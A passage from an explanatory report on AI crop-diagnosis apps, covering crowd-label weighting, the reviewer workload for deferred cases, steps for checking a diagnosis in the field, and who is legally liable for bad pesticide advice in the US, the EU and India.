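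A system's old answers can also return in other ways. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* reports that stored answers from the live service had entered prompts and training sets, which is one reason Digital Green's diagnosis scores are still provisional.

Where many users submit corrections, a service has to decide whom to believe. Pl@ntNet, which mainly identifies plant species, gives each user a weight that depends on a track record. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, give the formula:

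weight = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

Here n is the number of species the user has identified correctly, where each species identified only in other people's photographs counts as one tenth. A name becomes valid if its supporters' combined weight is at least 2 and at least 70% of the total weight of all votes on that plant.

A newcomer has a weight of 0.74, and a user with 100 species has 8.2. If three newcomers give one name and the user with 100 species gives another, that user has 79% of the weight and wins. A simple majority vote would have chosen the newcomers' name. Lefort and colleagues tested the method against the identifications of 98 botanical experts and found that weighting users by skill improved the labels. Pl@ntNet still used such trust ratings in 2026, according to *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* (2026).

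The weights don't prevent shared mistakes from being accepted. Three newcomers who all accept the same wrong suggestion from the app have a combined weight of 2.2, enough to make that identification valid if nobody objects. The method would also be harder to apply to diseases. A botanist can often identify a species from good photographs, but even five pathologists sometimes agreed on a wrong diagnosis of citrus leaves.

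### How many reviewers does a service need?

If a service receives 10,000 photographs a day, defers 20% of them to a person, and each review takes three minutes, the 2,000 deferred photographs require 100 hours of review a day. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on this, the service needs 17 people at work every day, or about 24 on staff if each works five days a week.

The total depends heavily on both assumptions.

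| Share deferred | 1 minute each | 3 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 hours | 50 hours | 167 hours |
| 20% | 33 hours | 100 hours | 333 hours |
| 40% | 67 hours | 200 hours | 667 hours |

A deferral rate of 40% is realistic, since Plantix and GPT-5.4 gave no diagnosis for about that share of farmers' photographs in the Digital Green comparison. Three minutes is probably enough to study a few photographs and check a dose, but a phone call to the farmer could easily take ten. The Ghanaian study doesn't report how long its officers took.

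Farmers also send photographs at an uneven rate. If wet weather doubles the number of deferred cases and the staff can still review only 100 hours of cases a day, the queue grows by 100 hours every day. After three days, a farmer whose case is deferred waits about three days for an answer, which is too long for some diseases. The service should therefore decide in advance what to tell farmers while they wait. Advice to remove infected leaves and hold off on pesticides is usually safer than the unreviewed recommendation.

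A small service may be able to review every report. Officers in the Ghanaian survey support an average of 1,481 farmers each. If 5% of those farmers sent one report a week, an officer would have 74 reports to check, which would take less than four hours at three minutes each. Some officers support many more farmers than the average, though.

If there aren't enough reviewers, the service should rank cases by how much harm a mistake could do as well as by confidence. A doubtful choice between two diseases with the same treatment can wait. A diagnosis that would lead a grower to cut down a citrus tree should go to a person even if the system is 95% confident. The random audit of 300 answers described above would add 15 hours, which is manageable once a month.

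### Checking a diagnosis in the field

Agronomists and farmers can check a recommendation without access to the service's review system. The first three steps require only a walk through the field.

1. Examine several plants, and look at upper and lower leaves on each. The Nuru cassava app became much more accurate when it checked six leaves per plant instead of one. Look at the stems and undersides too, and dig up a sick plant to check its roots. If the symptoms vary a lot, photograph each kind separately.

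2. Look for a pattern across the field. An infectious disease often starts in patches and spreads outwards, although spores that blow in on the wind can affect a whole field at once. Damage in straight lines often comes from a sprayer or fertiliser spreader, and damage that fades with distance from a neighbour's field suggests spray drift. If weeds and unrelated crops show the same symptoms, a chemical or the weather is a more likely cause than a disease, since most pathogens infect only a limited range of plants.

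3. Consider non-living causes. Write down recent sprays, fertiliser, frost, drought and flooding, and what the farm sprayed on the previous crop, since its residues can cause injury like that in the Chinese tobacco fields. Symptoms that appeared everywhere within a day or two of spraying are a strong sign of chemical injury.

4. Send a sample to a laboratory when the stakes are high, such as before cutting down trees or spraying a whole field with an expensive product. Ask the laboratory which part of the plant to send, because the wrong part can give a false negative, as leaves often did in young citrus trees. A county extension office, which Penn State Extension recommends for high-stakes questions, can usually help with this. Sending the result back to the app's developer also gives them a much better correction than a thumbs down.

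5. Read the label on the container. Penn State Extension advises farmers to consult it before acting on any pesticide advice they find online, including Tilva's. Check that it lists the crop and the problem, then check the dose, the pre-harvest interval and any warnings about mixing. If the label and the app disagree, follow the label.

6. Spray a small area first, if the label allows the product on the crop, and wait several days before treating the rest. A test on one of the 150 mu of sesame in Chuzhou would have revealed the damage within a day and cost the farmer about 1,000 yuan instead of 150,000. Some herbicides take weeks to show damage, so a healthy test strip after a few days is reassuring but not proof. It also can't show whether the harvest will contain too much residue.

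## Who may recommend a pesticide, and who answers for bad advice?

A farmer who sprays on an app's advice is usually legally responsible for the spraying and often bears the loss if it goes wrong. California and the European Union regulate people who advise on pesticides, but those rules predate AI advice. The EU's new product liability law treats an app as a product but doesn't cover damage to a commercial farmer's crop.

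### The label binds the farmer in the United States

Every registered pesticide in the United States carries a warning that using it contrary to its labelling breaks federal law, according to the National Pesticide Information Center's *Regulation of Pesticide Labels*. The rule applies even to a farmer who followed someone else's advice. The user is also responsible for residues on the crop and damage from spray drift, according to Rutgers Plant and Pest Advisory's *Pesticide User Responsibility*.

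The federal definition of misuse is narrower than the warning suggests. Under section 2(ee) of the federal pesticide act, a farmer may generally use less than the label dose, or spray against a pest that the label doesn't list, as long as the label lists the crop. If an app mistakes bacterial spot on a tomato for Septoria leaf spot and recommends a fungicide approved for tomatoes, a grower who sprays it at the label dose usually breaks no federal law, even though the spray is useless. Label law therefore does less to prevent treatments based on a wrong diagnosis than treatments not approved for the crop. Using a soybean herbicide on sesame, as in the Chuzhou plan, would break the law unless the label also listed sesame.

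The act also bans the sale of unregistered pesticides (US Code, section on unlawful acts, GovInfo) and leaves the licensing of advisers to the states.

### California's licence for advisers

In California, agricultural pest control advisers must have a licence, according to *CA Food & Agric Code Section 12001* (Public.Law). The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Agricultural Pest Control Adviser License Packet* (2026) sets out the requirements. Applicants need a degree in a relevant science with 42 semester units of core courses, or another approved mix of study and work. They must score at least 70% in an exam on laws and basic principles and in at least one of seven specialist exams, one of which covers plant pathogens. Advisers need 40 hours of further training every two years after their first renewal.

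Growers don't need a licence to make decisions about their own land. Government agriculture officials and University of California staff are also exempt, provided they put any advice about a specific plot in writing.

Licensed advisers must write down every recommendation. Public.Law's *Food and Agricultural Code section 12003* lists the contents, which include:

- the name and dose of each pesticide
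- the pest, the crop, the location and the acreage
- the suggested timing or conditions
- a warning of any damage that the adviser reasonably should have known was possible

The adviser signs and dates the document and gives the grower a copy before spraying. If it recommends a pesticide, the dealer and the person who applies it also get copies. The adviser keeps one for a year. A recommendation can't conflict with the product's registered labelling, according to Justia's *CA Food & Agri Code § 12971* (2011).

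These rules make clear who gave the advice and give the dealer a chance to spot a mistake. A chatbot's reply may contain the same facts, but nobody signs it or sends it to the dealer.

### Does an app need the licence?

The answer depends mostly on what counts as a recommendation. Public.Law's *Food and Agricultural Code section 11411* defines it as advice about "any particular application on any particular piece of property". The wording has not changed since 1978, so it predates diagnosis apps.

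| Advice | Is it about a particular application on a particular property? | Does it count as a recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed entry that lists chlorothalonil for Septoria leaf spot | No | Probably not |
| A chatbot's reply to a question that names only the crop and the disease | Not clearly | Uncertain |
| A chatbot's spraying plan for a grower's 40-acre field, with products, doses and a date | Yes | Probably |

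The company behind the app could argue that it supplies software and that the grower makes the decision. But the exemption for growers covers only their own decisions, and a human consultant couldn't avoid the licence by pointing out that the client makes the final decision. The company has a stronger argument when it doesn't know which field the advice is for.

A company might need a licence even if it gives no recommendation in this sense. The licence packet's definition of an adviser also includes anyone who claims to be an authority on agricultural pesticide use or solicits sales for it. A company that markets its app as a crop doctor and sells product placement beside the diagnosis could fit either description.

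The California Department of Pesticide Regulation (2026) lists unlicensed advice as a violation, but it is uncertain whether the state would apply the rule to an app. Software can't hold the licence because it can't submit college transcripts or sit an exam. A company could comply by having a licensed adviser review and sign each recommendation, much as extension officers in Ghana approve Pezego's drafts.

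### Training and certificates in the European Union

The European Union relies on training and on controls at the point of sale. *Directive 2009/128/EC* (2009), still in force in 2026, requires each member state to make training available to professional users, sellers and advisers, and to run a system for certifying their knowledge. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so the details differ.

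The strictest rule applies to buying. Member states must restrict sales of professional pesticides to people with a certificate, and sellers must have certified staff available at the time of sale to explain the risks and safety instructions. A farmer acting on an app's recommendation must therefore still buy the product from a business with trained staff. But unlike California's rules, the directive doesn't require anyone to show the seller the recommendation.

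The directive's definition of an adviser fits apps badly. It covers "any person who has acquired adequate knowledge" and gives advice professionally or as part of a commercial service. An app isn't a person, and a company whose model gives poor advice could argue that it does not itself have the knowledge the definition assumes. The directive doesn't directly ban uncertified people from giving advice, although a member state can.

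### Is crop advice high-risk under the AI Act?

Crop advice is probably not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a listed area, such as employment, education or law enforcement. The list includes critical infrastructure such as water and energy supply, but not crop advice or food production.

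A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a tractor or other machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed this category. According to its recitals, which guide its interpretation, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only to assist users or improve performance doesn't qualify. An app that names a disease and a fungicide would normally be excluded, but software that stops a robot sprayer from hitting people would not.

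Even a listed high-risk system has no such duties yet, because the amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Act's transparency rules have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They require that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious. This wouldn't have helped the farmer in Chuzhou, who knew he was using AI but not that its herbicide advice was wrong.

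### What the new product liability law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, even if the injured person can't prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. An older app may therefore stay under those rules, at least until its developer changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

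Software counts as a product whether or not customers pay for it, so a free commercial app is covered. The main exception is free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage.

| Damage after a bad spraying recommendation | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The farmer is poisoned by an excessive dose | Yes |
| A home gardener's tomatoes die | Yes |
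| A commercial farmer's crop dies | No, if the crop is used exclusively for professional purposes |
| A smallholder's crop dies, and the family would have eaten part of it | Possibly |
| A farm company loses a crop | No, because only natural persons can claim |

The third row excludes the most likely loss. A field of sesame grown entirely for sale is property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the farmer couldn't claim for it under the directive. The directive does cover property with both private and professional uses, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024). A smallholder who keeps some of the harvest for the family could argue that the crop falls into this category, but the directive is too new for courts to have tested that argument.

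A second obstacle is the distinction between software and information. According to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, software is a product, but the content of digital files such as e-books is not. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. An app maker could argue that a fixed text about a disease is like that health tip. The argument is weaker for a wrong diagnosis or dose that a model generates for one user, because the software produces the error.

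Where the directive applies, it makes claims easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can't exclude its liability in its terms of use. A court can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring the label.

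A farmer claiming for a lost commercial crop has to rely on national contract or negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

### India regulates makers and sellers

India's Insecticides Act of 1968 requires companies to register a pesticide before they import or manufacture it, and sellers need a licence. It has no licence for people who only give advice, so an app maker doesn't need one. The Act also exempts farmers who use a pesticide on land they cultivate, whereas farmers in the United States must follow the label there too. In January 2026, India's agriculture ministry published a draft Pesticides Management Bill to replace the Act.

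Expert validation in the government's own National Pest Surveillance System doesn't by itself settle who would pay for a lost crop.

### What disclaimers can do

Developers usually try to pass the risk to the user. Under the terms of a small pest-control tool from AIssisted Consulting, all treatment guidance is advisory and may contain errors or outdated information, and the user is responsible for following the law. The Chuzhou app had a shorter warning of this kind in its small print.

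Such a disclaimer doesn't make the advice safer, and its legal effect depends on the country and the kind of damage. In the United States, some farm data platforms disclaim negligence in their contracts, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Are You Liable if Your Big Data Platform Is Negligent*. Without an effective disclaimer, a court would ask whether other crop advisers would have made the same recommendation under the same conditions, and the program's provider would be liable if they would not have.

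In the EU, a disclaimer cannot exclude liability for an injury that the new directive covers. A disclaimer could matter more for damage to a commercial crop, because the directive doesn't cover that damage and national law decides whether it is valid.

### One rejected harvest

Suppose a tomato grower photographs a spotted leaf, and an app correctly diagnoses Septoria leaf spot but recommends a fungicide that the country's regulator hasn't approved for tomatoes. The grower sprays it, breathes in some of the spray, and pays $2,000 for medical treatment. A buyer's laboratory then finds the residue on the tomatoes, and the buyer rejects the $50,000 harvest.

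In the United States, it matters whether the product is registered at all.

| | No US registration | Registered, but not for tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Selling it | Illegal under federal law | Legal in itself |
| Spraying it on tomatoes | May break state law | Illegal under federal law |
| Selling tomatoes with its residue | Illegal unless the regulator has set a limit or an exemption | Illegal unless the regulator has set a limit or an exemption |

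The farmer is in the weakest position. The farmer applied the product and has a harvest nobody will buy, and a court could treat the failure to check the label as the farmer's own fault and reduce any compensation. The position isn't much better in the EU, where residues of any pesticide without a specific limit may not exceed 0.01 milligrams per kilogram.

If a licensed Californian adviser had copied the app's answer into a signed recommendation, the adviser would be responsible for it and couldn't pass that responsibility to the app. The recommendation would conflict with the label, so the state could penalise the adviser, and the farmer could sue for negligence. If the farmer used only the app, no adviser shares responsibility.

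The app maker could have caught the mistake by checking the product against the national register, so a court may find the error hard to excuse. In the United States, the farmer could sue for negligence, and the app maker would probably point to its disclaimer and the label. In the EU, the farmer could claim the medical costs under the new directive, but not the value of a commercial harvest. If the court found the farmer 25% at fault, it could reduce that payment from $2,000 to $1,500.

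Whether the seller is at fault depends on the product. A US dealer who sold an unregistered fungicide broke federal law, whatever the app recommended. If the product was registered for potatoes, the dealer may have done nothing wrong, unless the farmer mentioned the tomatoes or, in California, an adviser's written recommendation named them. A company that diagnoses the disease and also sells the pesticide could be liable for both the diagnosis and the sale.

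The farmer needs evidence, whoever the defendant is. An EU court can order a company to disclose its records only after the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The farmer should save the photograph, the full conversation with the app, the receipt and the container with its label, because the app may give a different answer the next time.
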